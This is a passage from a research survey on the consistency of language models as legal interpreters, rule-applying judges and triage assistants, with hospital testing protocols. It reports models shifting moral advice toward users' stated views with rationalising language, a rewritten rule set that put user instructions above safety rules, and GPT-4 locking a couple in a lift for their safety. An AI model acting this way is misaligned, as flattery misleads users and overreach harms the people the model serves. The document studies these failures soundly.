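|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 9 | 4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 8 of 9 | 46% | 7% | 4% |
| 7 of 9 | 41% | 27% | 14% |
| 6 of 9 | 7% | 34% | 33% |
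| 5 of 9 | 3% | 31% | 49% |

As a group, the models were only a little more consistent than coin flips, but GPT-4 was much more consistent. The smallest instruction-trained Llama model's nine answers split five to four on 129 of the 138 disputes, as they would if it always answered with the same word and the same letter. In the plain yes/no form, six of the 15 models gave the same verdict in at least 127 disputes, so their answers probably depended little on the facts.

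Some wordings changed the answer far more often than others. Models contradicted their own majority verdict 61% of the time when asked "Do you disagree that 'John is covered'?", compared with 9% for the plain yes/no question and 13% when "yes or no" was reversed to "no or yes". Without the four worst wordings, models' answers were unanimous on 33% of disputes, compared with about 6% expected from five coin flips.

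The nine-form result therefore looks worse than it is, at least for GPT-4. A single confusing form can stop all nine answers from agreeing, and GPT-4's probabilities changed most with the double negative "Do you disagree that 'John is not covered'?" The researchers acknowledge that people find double negatives hard too. Participants in the earlier experiment saw only one form, so we don't know how often they would have contradicted themselves.

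### Whether the answers match people's

The same study compared the models with the human participants, about 30 of whom had judged each dispute. For each model, the researchers subtracted the probability of "not covered" from that of "covered" and used a straight line to predict the share of people who said "covered" from the difference. R² is the proportion of the variation in that share that the line accounts for. In the best form for each model, it was 0.60 for GPT-4, 0.52 for the largest instruction-trained Llama model and at most 0.27 for the rest.

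GPT-4's probabilities identified the majority verdict in 83% of disputes, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". The 83% overstates GPT-4's accuracy, because the researchers used the human answers to decide how high its probability had to be to count as "covered". In one dispute, an artist filled her bathtub with paint, the tub cracked and the paint damaged her walls. Her policy covered a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4 gave "covered" a high probability, but only 17% of people thought the damage was covered.

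Purushothama and colleagues think that an error in one case out of six defeats the purpose of consulting a model. They also describe a study in which Martínez draws a more favourable conclusion from similar numbers. GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople on 78% of questions from real cases, and Martínez argues that courts do no better. If so, a model could be a reasonable guide to ordinary meaning when the party relying on its answer has not chosen the wording. It would not help much if a party could try several wordings and show the court only the most convenient answer.

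### Two thousand paraphrases and the defenders' reply

In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*, the legal scholar Jonathan Choi tested language models on five contract disputes from Arbel and Hoffman's 2024 article. That article had used 20 machine-written paraphrases, while Choi had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 for each dispute. He concluded that the models' judgments were highly sensitive to wording.

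Choi reported how widely the judgments spread, but not how often the verdict changed. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, worked this out from his figures for GPT-4.1:

| Dispute | Share of paraphrases that changed the verdict |
|---|---|
| Two most stable | At most 1.8% and 3.0% |
| Intermediate | 2–9% |
| Two least stable | 28–52% and 31–47% |

They point out that all five disputes are among the most contested questions that reach appeal courts. A close case may well deserve a probability near 50%, and small changes in wording will then switch a model's answer between yes and no. But judges have little need for a chatbot in easy cases. In a close case, a judge would want the model to report that the question is close under every wording, which a yes-or-no answer can't convey.

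Some of the changes may also be legitimate, because Claude reworded the whole scenario as well as the question, and Purushothama and colleagues note that its versions sometimes differed substantially. The measured rate of change also depends on how the answer is read. For one dispute, Arbel and Hoffman calculate that first-word probabilities imply a changed verdict in at least 28% of paraphrases, while Choi's other measure, based on confidence, implies at most 3.5%. Arbel and Hoffman also cite research in which the most likely first word often didn't match the answer the model then wrote. This problem seems small in the nine-form study, where a manual check of one Llama model found a match in 1,217 of 1,242 replies. Still, both studies forced an immediate verdict, whereas a judge who consults a chatbot will usually get several paragraphs.

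Arbel and Hoffman's main reply is that people vary too. Choi also asked people and models about everyday categories, such as whether a taco is a sandwich. A typical person's answer was 21–23 points away from the average, while the three models were 19.7 to 24.1 points away. So a model was about as good a guide to public opinion as one person picked at random. That is a low standard for a tool that might replace a survey, since the average of 30 randomly chosen people would typically be only about four points off. The comparison also mixes disagreement between people, who may each hold a steady view, with changes in a single model's answers when Choi paraphrased the question.

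Models reportedly agree with each other more than people do, but this may be because they share a bias. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models with people on 25 questions about what is reasonable. The models' answers were broadly similar to people's, but they varied less and favoured governments and corporations more.

Arbel and Hoffman's best evidence comes from an experiment with known correct answers. They hid a clause that the parties to a real contract had negotiated, and asked laypeople, lawyers and models to predict it from the rest of the contract. Laypeople chose correctly about half the time, lawyers 59% of the time and models 88%, and the models' answers hardly changed with the prompt. Where the parties had agreed on something unusual, the models were right about 60% of the time. This is good evidence that models can predict commercial terms, but it doesn't show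 whether ordinary people would call a trampoline "landscaping". Arbel and Hoffman advise against letting models draft decisions, and want judges who use a model to tell the parties beforehand which model, prompt and settings they will use. Fixing the prompt in advance would make it harder for a judge to try different wordings until one produced the answer they wanted.

### Newer models

Purushothama and colleagues chose models with little training beyond the initial stage on large amounts of text, because Newsom's argument depends on that stage. Their results are therefore better evidence against his argument than against the chatbots of 2026.

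Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider describe a follow-up in which they tested GPT-5 on similar disputes, with fewer forms of the question and new human judgments. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 was relatively robust to rewording, but its answers still didn't track people's well, so they weren't a good measure of ordinary meaning.

Reasoning doesn't always help. *Too Fast, Too Shallow* (2026) tested 19 models on constitutional arguments. The models were heavily influenced by logically irrelevant features and labelled fewer than 70% of the cases correctly. Some medium-sized models without reasoning did better than the open reasoning models. *Beyond Expert Benchmarks* rewrote legal problems as a calm layperson might describe them, then as a distressed one might. The rewording had almost no effect on one of three frontier models but did affect the other two, so a result for one current model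 is weak evidence about another.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) varied whether the defendant in an appeal was sympathetic, which should not affect the ruling. When precedent favoured upholding the original decision, newer models almost always upheld it for both kinds of defendant. Their rulings varied more when precedent favoured overturning it. Since courts uphold most decisions, a habit of upholding would produce the same pattern. The models' consistency when precedent favoured upholding may therefore owe less to careful reading of precedent than it seems to.

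### When average accuracy hides the changes

A model can also change its answer when the question stays the same and only the text around it changes. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of invented words in front of questions from four benchmarks. They collected 20 answers to each question without this filler and 20 with it, using ten different fillers. If Δᵢ is the accuracy on question i with filler minus the accuracy without it, then:

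- average change = the mean of Δᵢ
- instability = the mean of |Δᵢ|, which ignores whether accuracy rose or fell
- worst-tail degradation = the average drop among the 10% of questions that suffered most

Suppose adding filler raises accuracy by 50 points on two questions out of ten and lowers it by 50 points on two others. The average change is zero, but the instability is 20 points and the worst-tail degradation is 50.

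Chance alone would produce some instability, because a model that is right half the time won't always get exactly ten out of twenty answers right. The researchers estimated this effect by resampling the answers given without filler, and subtracted it. The table shows results for four models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, with reasoning switched off. The last three columns are in percentage points.

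| Model | Accuracy without filler | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

GPT-4.1's overall accuracy didn't change at all, but on the worst-affected tenth of the questions it fell by nearly 20 points.

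A tester can't easily predict which questions a model will answer worse after rewording. The changes in one model's answers were uncorrelated with those in another's, and ambiguous questions were no more affected than clear ones. Answers changed somewhat more on questions where the model was already uncertain, but in either direction. Finding a model's weak points therefore requires testing that model.

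Ordinary text such as unrelated web pages also made GPT-5.4 unstable, and earlier questions and answers in the same conversation caused the most instability. A hospital that used one long conversation for a whole shift would create similar conditions, which it could avoid by starting a new conversation for each patient.

Reasoning reduced the models' sensitivity to rewording but didn't eliminate it. Asking GPT-4.1 to work step by step lowered its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4. For GPT-5.4, a small amount of reasoning helped a lot, but raising the effort from medium to high didn't reduce the worst-tail degradation any further.

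### When the user reveals an opinion

A user's question often suggests the answer the user hopes for. In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) tested how such hints affect moral advice. They simulated 48,000 conversations with four models about 200 dilemmas. In each dilemma, the simulated user asked whether to do something and gave one reason for it and one against. In some conversations, the user also said "I think I should" or "I think I should not". A judge model then scored the final advice from −1 (definitely don't) to 1 (definitely do).

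GPT-5.4 Pro and two Gemini models moved towards the user's view by 0.04 to 0.13 points on average, or 2% to 6.5% of the scale, and by up to 1.5 points in individual dilemmas. Claude Opus 4.6 showed no significant shift. After the user stated a view, models also more often used language that a second judge model classed as rationalising, such as reasons chosen to let the user go ahead with a clear conscience. The models that shifted most also rationalised most. A reader of only one of these conversations would probably find the advice well argued, so the bias is hard to detect without comparing conversations about the same dilemma.

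The order of the two reasons affected the verdict more often. In 13–22% of cases, reversing the order changed whether the model recommended the action, usually in favour of the reason that came last. This happened mainly when the user gave the reasons in separate messages. Giving the reasons separately rather than together also changed the recommendation in 10–24% of cases.

Some of these changes are probably noise. The researchers set the temperature to zero but didn't repeat identical conversations to see how often the advice changed, and the judge model gave the same score as human raters only 86% of the time. A user's opinion can also be relevant to a personal dilemma, as when it shows what the user could accept, but the effect of order is harder to justify.

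Tennant and colleagues report that irrelevant remarks, such as comments about the weather, had no effect, but they measured the effect as an average shift in scores. Zhang and colleagues found with filler that an average near zero can hide large changes in both directions, so the result needs to be checked for each dilemma.

### How to build a paraphrase test

A hospital could test its triage assistant's use of "urgent" as follows:

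1. Collect about 100 real notes with the patients' names removed. Include plenty of borderline cases, because changes are likeliest there.
2. Write eight wordings of each case. Change one thing at a time, such as the order of the symptoms, the form of the question or a synonym. If a model writes the paraphrases, a person should read them all.
3. Confirm that the wordings mean the same. Ask two clinicians who haven't seen the assistant's answers to compare each version with the original, and discard any that they think could change the label.
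4. Balance the expected answers by asking "Is this patient urgent?" in half the wordings and "Is this patient routine?" in the other half. Leave out double negatives unless staff really write that way.
5. Add irrelevant material to some prompts, such as another patient's note, and in others a remark that the nurse thinks the patient can wait.
6. Run every prompt several times to allow for chance variation.

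The results should show changes for each patient, not only totals. For example, the assistant might mark 15 of the 100 patients as urgent under each of two wordings. If five of those patients change from urgent to routine and five others change from routine to urgent, the totals match but ten patients have received conflicting labels. The tester should list those ten for clinicians to read, and count changes from urgent to routine separately.

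As with the clusters of questions about concept hierarchies, the share of unanimous results depends on the number of wordings, so the share of conflicting pairs is a better summary. If m of n wordings give the label "urgent", then:

- share of conflicting pairs = 2m(n − m) / (n(n − 1))

With eight wordings, a seven-to-one split means that 25% of the pairs of wordings get different answers, and an even split means that 57% do. In the insurance study, GPT-4's average across the 138 disputes works out at 31%, while coin tosses would average 50%.

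Finally, the hospital should give the same notes to some of its nurses. Each nurse should label every patient twice, a few weeks apart, using differently worded notes mixed in with others. This measures how often a nurse changes her own label, which is the fair comparison for how often the assistant changes its label. Disagreement between nurses shows which patients are borderline. If the assistant changes its label only for patients on whom the nurses disagree, the protocol may need a clearer rule. If it changes its label for patients on whom they all agree, the fault is in the assistant.

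## Testing whether a rule keeps its meaning among other rules

A hospital's protocol may contain dozens of rules. A model may apply a rule correctly when it is the only one in the prompt, but interpret it differently when the others are included. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, tested six models for this. For most rules, the models reported violations less often when the prompt included the whole set.

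### Why developers have models apply rules

AI companies write down how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, has rules against lying and against encouraging self-harm, along with advice on tone. Checking answers against such rules is more work than people could do by hand, so developers use judge models for much of it.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes the two phases of Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic. In the first, a model answers a prompt, a copy of the model criticises the answer using one randomly chosen principle, and the model revises it. The developers then train a model on the revisions. In the second phase, a judge model picks whichever of two answers better fits a randomly chosen principle, and further training rewards answers like the ones it picks. If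 the judge interprets a principle inconsistently, the training signal is inconsistent too.

Constitutional AI shows the judge one principle at a time. Developers can instead put the whole set in one prompt, which reduces the number of queries more than it reduces the cost. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared the two methods on lists of about five criteria. Judging each criterion separately took 4.9 times as many queries but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, mostly because the judge has to write a verdict and an explanation for each criterion either way. *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for such evaluations, uses separate queries to keep judges from conflating criteria.

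### When a verdict on the set counts as inconsistent

In the study by Liao and colleagues, a judge says whether a response breaks a rule, and its answer counts as 1 for yes, ½ for unsure and 0 for no. Let s be a conversation, C a set of rules and cᵢ one rule in the set. Y_C(s) is the judge's verdict on the whole set, and Y_cᵢ(s) is its verdict on one rule in a separate query. The judgment is inconsistent if:

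- Y_C(s) ≠ max Y_cᵢ(s), taken over all the rules in C

The right-hand side is the strictest verdict on any single rule. The definition assumes that a response breaks the set if it breaks any rule. It also assumes that a judge should be unsure about the set if they find no violation but are unsure about any rule. The inconsistency rate is the share of conversations with an inconsistent judgment.

An exhausted parent asked for a plain yes or no on whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old. The response said it was generally safe for short-term use, gave a typical dose and added that in the parent's place it would "probably try it for a few weeks". Claude Haiku 5.5 first judged this response against only one rule, "Provide information without giving regulated advice". It found a violation because it considered the dose and personal recommendation together to be medical advice.

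When Claude saw all 57 rules, it considered the same features of the response and also noticed that the response didn't urge the parent to consult a paediatrician. But it wrote "I don't see major violations" and answered no. The strictest separate verdict is 1 and the verdict on the set is 0, so the judgment is inconsistent. The rule makes no exception for minor violations, so Claude seems to have applied a higher threshold when it had more rules to check.

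### What the six judges did

The judges were Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-5.6 Luna and four open-weight models: Olmo 3 32B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-OSS-120B and Muse Glimmer 30B. The researchers cut the Model Spec down to 57 short rules, such as "Be warm" and "Do not lie", and left out OpenAI's ranking of them. They took 500 conversations from three collections, one of them a catalogue of unexpected AI behaviour, and ran every query five times at temperature 1. In the main version of the query that covered the whole set of rules, the judge had to give a verdict on each rule before its overall verdict.

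Depending on the judge, between 37 and 45 of the 57 rules (64.9% to 78.9%) had a significantly different violation rate within the set. The judges were more lenient in nearly all of these cases. Many of the largest shifts were in rules about style, such as "Be concise and conversational", but all six judges also found fewer violations of "No other objectives", which forbids a model from pursuing aims that nobody gave it.

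The evidence is less uniform for other safety rules. Liao and colleagues name three rules from the Model Spec's highest rank that judges read more leniently within the set. But the caption of their main chart lists at least two of these, on acting within an agreed scope and preventing imminent harm, among the rules that at least one judge read more strictly. The conversations also contained almost no violations of some of the most serious rules, such as the ban on sexual content involving minors, so the study can't show whether judges would read those more leniently.

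The inconsistency rate rose with the number of rules, from roughly 10–30% with two rules to 40–80% with all 57.

### Misreading the rules or miscounting the verdicts

A judge could contradict its separate verdicts because it reads the rules differently within the set, or because it reads them the same way but combines the results badly. To find out which, Liao and colleagues compared each overall verdict with the 57 verdicts in the same reply and found almost no conflicts. They conclude that the judges combine verdicts correctly but read the rules differently within the set.

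This is probably mostly right, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the prompt told the judges exactly how to combine the verdicts, and a judge could also decide on the overall verdict first and then fill in the list to match. Muse Glimmer appears to have done this when judging a response that suggested aiming a low-power laser at an aircraft to synchronise two clocks. It found a violation when given only the rule "Comply with applicable laws", because US law forbids pointing lasers at aircraft. When given all the rules, it wrote "I think overall no violation" and then marked every rule "no".

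In psychology, a halo effect occurs when an overall impression influences ratings of separate qualities. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured this effect in 12 judge models that scored essays. Whether the models showed a larger effect than human raters depended on how the researchers calibrated the comparison, so the halo effect is only a possible explanation here.

Judges may also reason less about each rule when given many at once. In another conversation, a woman who had been drinking asked whether to take over driving from her drunker husband, and the response told her to do so. When GPT-OSS was given only the rule against encouraging illicit behaviour, it reasoned at length about whether she might be over the limit and found a violation. When the rule was one of 57, it wrote two short sentences about it and found no violation.

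### How much of the inconsistency could be noise?

As with the clusters of questions about concept hierarchies, one mistaken answer can make the whole result inconsistent. Suppose a response breaks no rules, and the judge correctly clears it when given all the rules together. If each check of a single rule has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm among K rules is 1 − 0.98ᴷ.

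| Number of rules | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 57 | 68% |

A small, constant error rate could therefore produce a rise much like the one in the study.

Liao and colleagues checked for this in two ways. First, they measured how often each procedure disagreed with itself when repeated, and averaged the two rates. In the example above, this average would rise from about 4% with two rules to 22% with 57, because the false alarms would differ from one repeat to the next. In the study, the average stayed low and roughly constant.

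They also recalculated the inconsistency rate from the median of five verdicts, so that a rule counted as broken only if it was judged broken in at least three of the five runs. If each run had a random 2% chance of a false alarm, at least three would be wrong about once in 13,000 checks, which would affect only 0.4% of conversations even with 57 rules. The recalculated rate closely followed the original one, so random error can't explain most of the rise.

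Neither check removes stable errors. If a judge wrongly decides in all five runs that a polite but formal answer breaks "Be warm", the median is wrong too. A judge has more chances to make such a mistake with 57 rules than with two, so the rising inconsistency rate doesn't prove that the reading of each rule shifts further as the set grows.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation*, had models score answers to scientific questions from 0 to 4 on several criteria. For Qwen3-32B, a criterion's score on its own and its score in a list differed by an average of 0.20 points when the list had two criteria and 0.36 when it had eight. These are averages per criterion, so the increase doesn't come from adding up differences over a longer list.

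The comparison of individual rules by Liao and colleagues avoids the problem in the same way:

- shift for a rule = its violation rate within the full set − its violation rate alone

False alarms about other rules can't affect this figure, and random errors that are equally common in both settings cancel out on average. The researchers also corrected for testing 57 rules at once. The finding that judges apply most rules more leniently when given the whole set is therefore better supported than any particular inconsistency rate. But it doesn't show which interpretation is correct, since a judge that is too strict when given a rule alone will seem lenient by comparison when given the whole set.

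### Which verdict is more accurate?

The study had no answer key, and some of the verdicts on rules judged separately look too strict. For example, one response suggested that a user who felt unreal lightly touch the back of the throat to trigger the gag reflex. When Gemma was given only the rule "Try to prevent imminent real-world harm", it judged, after some hesitation, that the response broke the rule. When the rule was part of the set, Gemma cleared the response because the response also directed the user to professional help, which is at least as defensible a verdict.

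Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) did have reference labels in *RubricEval*, and found that models judged criteria more accurately in separate queries than in a whole checklist. With reasoning, GPT-4.1 scored 82% on separate criteria and 70% on whole checklists, and an older Qwen model scored 77% and 70%. But the way they built the test favoured separate queries. They kept only criteria on which four judge models had disagreed when reading the whole checklist, and took many of the labels from the same models' unanimous verdicts on single criteria.

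Rao and Callison-Burch used human labels and newer judges, including GPT-5.6 Luna, and found little difference in accuracy between whole lists and separate queries. They made 27 comparisons, each of one judge on one set of material. The two methods were equally accurate to within five percentage points in 16 comparisons, and seven were inconclusive. Of the other four, whole lists were more accurate in two and separate queries in two.

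One of the gains came from greater leniency. When Luna graded language learners' essays one criterion at a time, its marks averaged 1.28 levels below those of human raters. When it graded with the whole list at once, they averaged 1.05 levels below, and its accuracy rose from 14% to 20%. On this task, the separate verdicts would have been a poor standard for correcting the ones made with the whole list. None of these lists had more than ten criteria, though, so the result may not hold for a list of 57 rules.

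### When the surrounding text should change a reading

Lawyers have long held that surrounding words can properly change what a provision means. In 1961 the US Supreme Court considered a tax law that gave relief for income from "exploration, discovery, or prospecting". Two companies claimed the relief for income from inventions, including drugs and cameras. The Court ruled against them because "discovery", which could cover a new drug on its own, meant finding minerals when it appeared beside "exploration" and "prospecting".

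Liao and colleagues quote two principles that American courts use: a text "must be construed as a whole", and courts should read its provisions as compatible where they can. By these principles, some of the judges' leniency is reasonable. A long answer to a complicated question breaks "Be concise and conversational" if a judge reads that rule alone, but another rule in the set, "Be thorough but efficient", is a good reason to accept it. Few responses could satisfy a strict, separate reading of all 57 rules, so a judge that always matched its strictest separate verdict would sometimes be wrong about the set. The researchers accept that other definitions of inconsistency may be useful.

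A change in how a model reads a rule is legitimate if something in the text justifies it. In the melatonin case, Claude cited no other rule that permits medical advice, and it's hard to find one in the list. Stenseke and colleagues require a model to state its reason for a moral exception, and that requirement would work here too.

Shuffling a list of criteria or adding unrelated ones doesn't justify interpreting any criterion differently, so no score should change. Yu and colleagues tested both changes, taking the added criteria from unrelated conversations. An answer failed if even one of its seven or eight scores changed. After shuffling, Qwen3-14B kept all its scores for only 26% of the scientific answers. After the additions, Qwen3-32B kept all its scores for only 20%. When the researchers repeated identical prompts, the models' scores matched at least 98% of the time, so chance was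 not the main cause.

Courts also settle conflicts between provisions openly. Federal law overrides state law, for example, and judges publish reasons that a higher court can review. The Model Spec ranks its rules in five levels. When Liao and colleagues restored this ranking and told the model judges that higher rules override lower ones, inconsistency fell for three judges, rose for two and didn't change significantly for Olmo.

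They then ignored missed violations of lower-ranked rules, which a higher rule might excuse. Even when they counted only the 20 top-ranked rules, every judge was inconsistent in at least 20% of conversations. That is worrying, because lower-ranked rules can't excuse breaking a top-ranked one. Stable false alarms could still account for some of the inconsistency, since a judge has many chances to raise one across 20 rules.

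Ranking rules by priority doesn't settle what each rule means. In an experiment by He and colleagues, GPT-4 controlled an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, in which preventing harm to humans outranks obeying them. When a couple asked for the lobby during a lockdown against a deadly virus, GPT-4 locked them in the lift for their own safety. It followed the ranking, but it read "harm" broadly enough to justify imprisoning them.

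### Three remedies

Liao and colleagues tried changing the prompt, training the judge and rewriting the rules. They compared three prompts: a plain question about whether the response broke any rule, a version encouraging the judge to consider each rule first, and a version requiring it to write down a verdict on each rule. The table gives the inconsistency rates.

| Judge | Plain | Encouraged | Forced |
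|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 75% | 72% | 66% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72% | 66% | 72% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 63% | 51% | 47% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 59% | 58% | 61% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 44% | 38% | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 41% | 40% |

Forcing a written verdict on each rule helped three judges but made Claude and Muse Glimmer worse. Encouragement significantly helped three judges and harmed none, so it is a sensible default, but every judge was still inconsistent in more than a third of conversations. A developer would have to test the prompts on the judge they intend to use.

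Training had a larger effect. The researchers trained Gemma with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model gives several answers to a prompt and learns to favour those that receive the most reward. The reward was higher when Gemma's verdict on the whole set was more likely to match the strictest verdict it had originally given on the rules separately. On new conversations, its inconsistency rate fell from 71% to 38%. Training changed 36% of its verdicts on the whole set but only 4% of its verdicts on single rules. The training took 31 hours on four high-end chips, and afterwards Gemma wrote about 2,200 tokens of reasoning per judgment instead of 1,600.

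The same training went wrong for Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, which became much more consistent mostly by answering that nearly every response broke the rules. This suggests that when the model checked the rules separately, it found at least one violation in most responses, so always answering "yes" earned a good reward. Liao and colleagues point out that developers could equally well train the separate verdicts to match the verdict on the set. Developers therefore need to decide which reading they want before training.

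The third remedy, RuleForge, leaves the judge alone and rewrites the rules. It develops an idea from He and colleagues, who had found that revising ambiguous rules made a panel of judges agree more often. In RuleForge, one model looks for conversations that divide a panel of judges, and another rewrites the rules to reduce the disagreement. If pⱼ is the share of the panel giving verdict j, then:

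- ambiguity = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

This measure is 0 when the judges all agree and 1 when they split evenly between yes and no. A model also assesses a penalty for rewrites that depart from a rule's original intent.

The researchers ran RuleForge ten times and tested the two rewritten sets with the highest reward. These changed 18% and 21% of conversations from inconsistent to consistent, and about 4% from consistent to inconsistent. Developing and testing the method took 460 hours of chip time. Both new sets included an explicit ranking, which may be why they helped.

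One of the rankings shows why people must check the results. When rules conflict, it puts the user's explicit instructions first and the safety and legal rules second, which reverses the Model Spec's order. A user could therefore override the rules against encouraging self-harm or revealing private information. The same rewrite replaced "Do not lie" with a ban on factually incorrect information outside fiction, so an honest mistake would break the rule. The model that assessed intent gave this set no penalty. Liao and colleagues consider both sets valid readings of the unranked list, but they say people should check every rewrite and a set's designers should choose its ranking.

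### Testing a hospital's protocol

To test its triage assistant, a hospital could take 100 patient notes and ask about each rule in the protocol both alone and with the full protocol in the prompt. The tester should compare the answers rule by rule, using the same number of repeats as in the paraphrase test and again counting lost "urgent" labels separately. Shuffling the rules and adding a few from another department would show how much of the change is unjustified.

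Clinicians should then read the cases where the answers differ. Suppose one rule classifies any fever in a baby under three months as urgent, and another classifies a mild fever on the day after a vaccination as routine. The assistant might then label a recently vaccinated baby urgent under the first rule alone but routine under the full protocol. If the clinicians agree with the second label, they should write the exception into the first rule, so that it applies even when the assistant receives that rule alone. If they disagree with it, they should say which rule takes priority and run the test again.

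Separate queries for every rule may be too slow or expensive for daily use. The hospital could use them only for the few rules where a missed patient would be in danger, act on the strictest verdict for those, and check the rest in a single query. Nurses would see more false alarms, so the hospital should first measure how many these rules produce for patients whom clinicians consider routine.

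## Separating chance variation from stable contradiction in reasoning

A hospital whose triage assistant gives inconsistent labels could run each patient's note several times and average the results. This helps if the labels vary by chance, but not if the assistant contradicts itself the same way every time, for example by always labelling a recently vaccinated baby urgent under one rule and routine under the full protocol. The tester therefore has to find out which kind of failure the assistant has before the hospital pays for a remedy.

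### Splitting the error into bias and variance

Suppose a tester runs one question many times and scores each run 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. If w is the share of wrong answers, the average score is also w, and the error has two parts:

- bias² = w², the squared distance between the average score and the ideal score of 0
- variance = w(1 − w), the spread of single runs around their average
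- error = bias² + variance = w

Two models that both get 40% of their answers wrong can differ completely in how much of that error is stable and how much is due to chance. One might always fail the same 40% of questions and answer the rest correctly, while the other has a 40% chance of failing each question.

| | Always fails the same 4 in 10 | Fails every question 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
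| Error | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Bias² | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.24 |
| Variance as a share of error | 0 | 0.6 |
| Error after averaging five runs | 0.40 | 0.21 |

Averaging E independent runs divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged. The second model's error therefore falls to 0.16 + 0.24/5, or about 0.21, while the first model's stays at 0.40. (Taking the most common answer, a remedy discussed later, can do better still.)

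A high variance share doesn't guarantee that averaging will produce the right answer. Suppose a model never picks the right label out of four, but picks one of the other three at random. If the tester adds up the squared errors across the four labels, variance accounts for a third of the total. Averaging would make the model's output steadier, but it would never produce the right label.

### The Hot Mess study

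Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this split in *The Hot Mess of AI* to ask whether capable models fail consistently or erratically. They studied this for safety reasons, since a model that steadily pursues the wrong goal needs different precautions from one that fails at random.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, with reasoning switched on. The tasks included multiple-choice exams in science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), repairing real software with fixes checked by automatic tests, and questions about how an AI system would behave on matters such as its own survival. They collected at least 30 answers to most questions. On the exams, each run also had different worked examples in the prompt, so the variance includes some sensitivity to the prompt as well as randomness from sampling.

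For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used probabilities instead of a simple right or wrong. Let f(c) be the probability that a model gives to option c in one run, and let f̄(c) be the average over runs (a geometric mean, rescaled so that the options add up to 1). Then:

- error = the average over runs of −ln f(correct option)
- bias² = −ln f̄(correct option)
- variance = the average over runs of Σ f̄(c) ln(f̄(c)/f(c)), summed over the options
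- variance share = total variance over all questions / total error over all questions

Suppose a question has two options and a model assigns the right one a probability of 90% in one run and 10% in the next. The error is 1.20, of which 0.69 is bias² and 0.51 is variance, so the variance share is 42%. A model that assigned the right option 30% in both runs would have the same error but a variance share of zero. Two other ways of splitting the error gave similar results.

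The clearest finding was that, on every task, the variance share was higher for questions that a model reasoned about for longer. Models reason longer about harder questions, so the researchers also split the runs of each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer half still had a higher variance share, even though the two halves were about equally accurate.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. The share of error due to variance fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, though that trend was very noisy. The researchers also trained small models from scratch to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. With increasing model size, bias fell much faster than variance.

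To test averaging, Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in proportion to group size and bias didn't change, as the theory predicts. Settings that allow more reasoning also lowered the variance share slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. They point out that averaging is often impractical when a model acts in the world, because it can't undo one attempt to make another. For example, a hospital can average five triage labels before anyone sees the patient, but not the treatments that follow.

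### Objections to the study

RobertM objects in *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the variance share is unrelated to how often a model fails. A model with tiny, almost entirely random errors gets a share near 1, while a broken model that gives the same answer to everything gets 0. The objection is correct, and Hägele and colleagues now call the measure "error-incoherence" and state that it is separate from the overall error. Anyone who uses it should also report the error rate.

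RobertM also argues that the paper overemphasised its results on model size, because in most experiments the variance share stayed level or fell as models grew. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that it rose clearly in two of three settings. One was the artificial task with the mathematical surface. The other was a survey in which one group ranked AI models, animals, people and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. But neither measured the errors of a working language model. In their revised summary, the authors call the relationship "inconsistent", which fits the evidence better.

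The finding on length has a different weakness. *Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* suggests that on many questions, a long argument can plausibly justify more of the answers than a short one can. If so, the result comes from the questions rather than the models, and comparing longer and shorter runs can't rule this out. The Hot Mess paper doesn't show that shortening a model's reasoning would make it steadier, and the settings that allowed more reasoning mostly made models steadier.

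More random mistakes don't necessarily raise variance's share of the error. If a model's chance of failing each question rises from 10% to 40%, the variance share under simple right-or-wrong scoring falls from 0.9 to 0.6. This undercuts the argument of a commenter on RobertM's post, who thought the finding was trivial because harder tasks cause more mistakes and mistakes count as variance.

*The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines failures with different causes. A model may lose track of something it read early in a long task, fail to look for information it needs, or understand the situation and still choose badly. The post predicts that the first is the most common, and proposes repeating the relevant information just before the decision to see whether the failure disappears. It offers no data, but the test would be easy to run. If a triage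 assistant sometimes overlooks an allergy at the top of a long note, moving the allergy to the end may work better than averaging ten runs.

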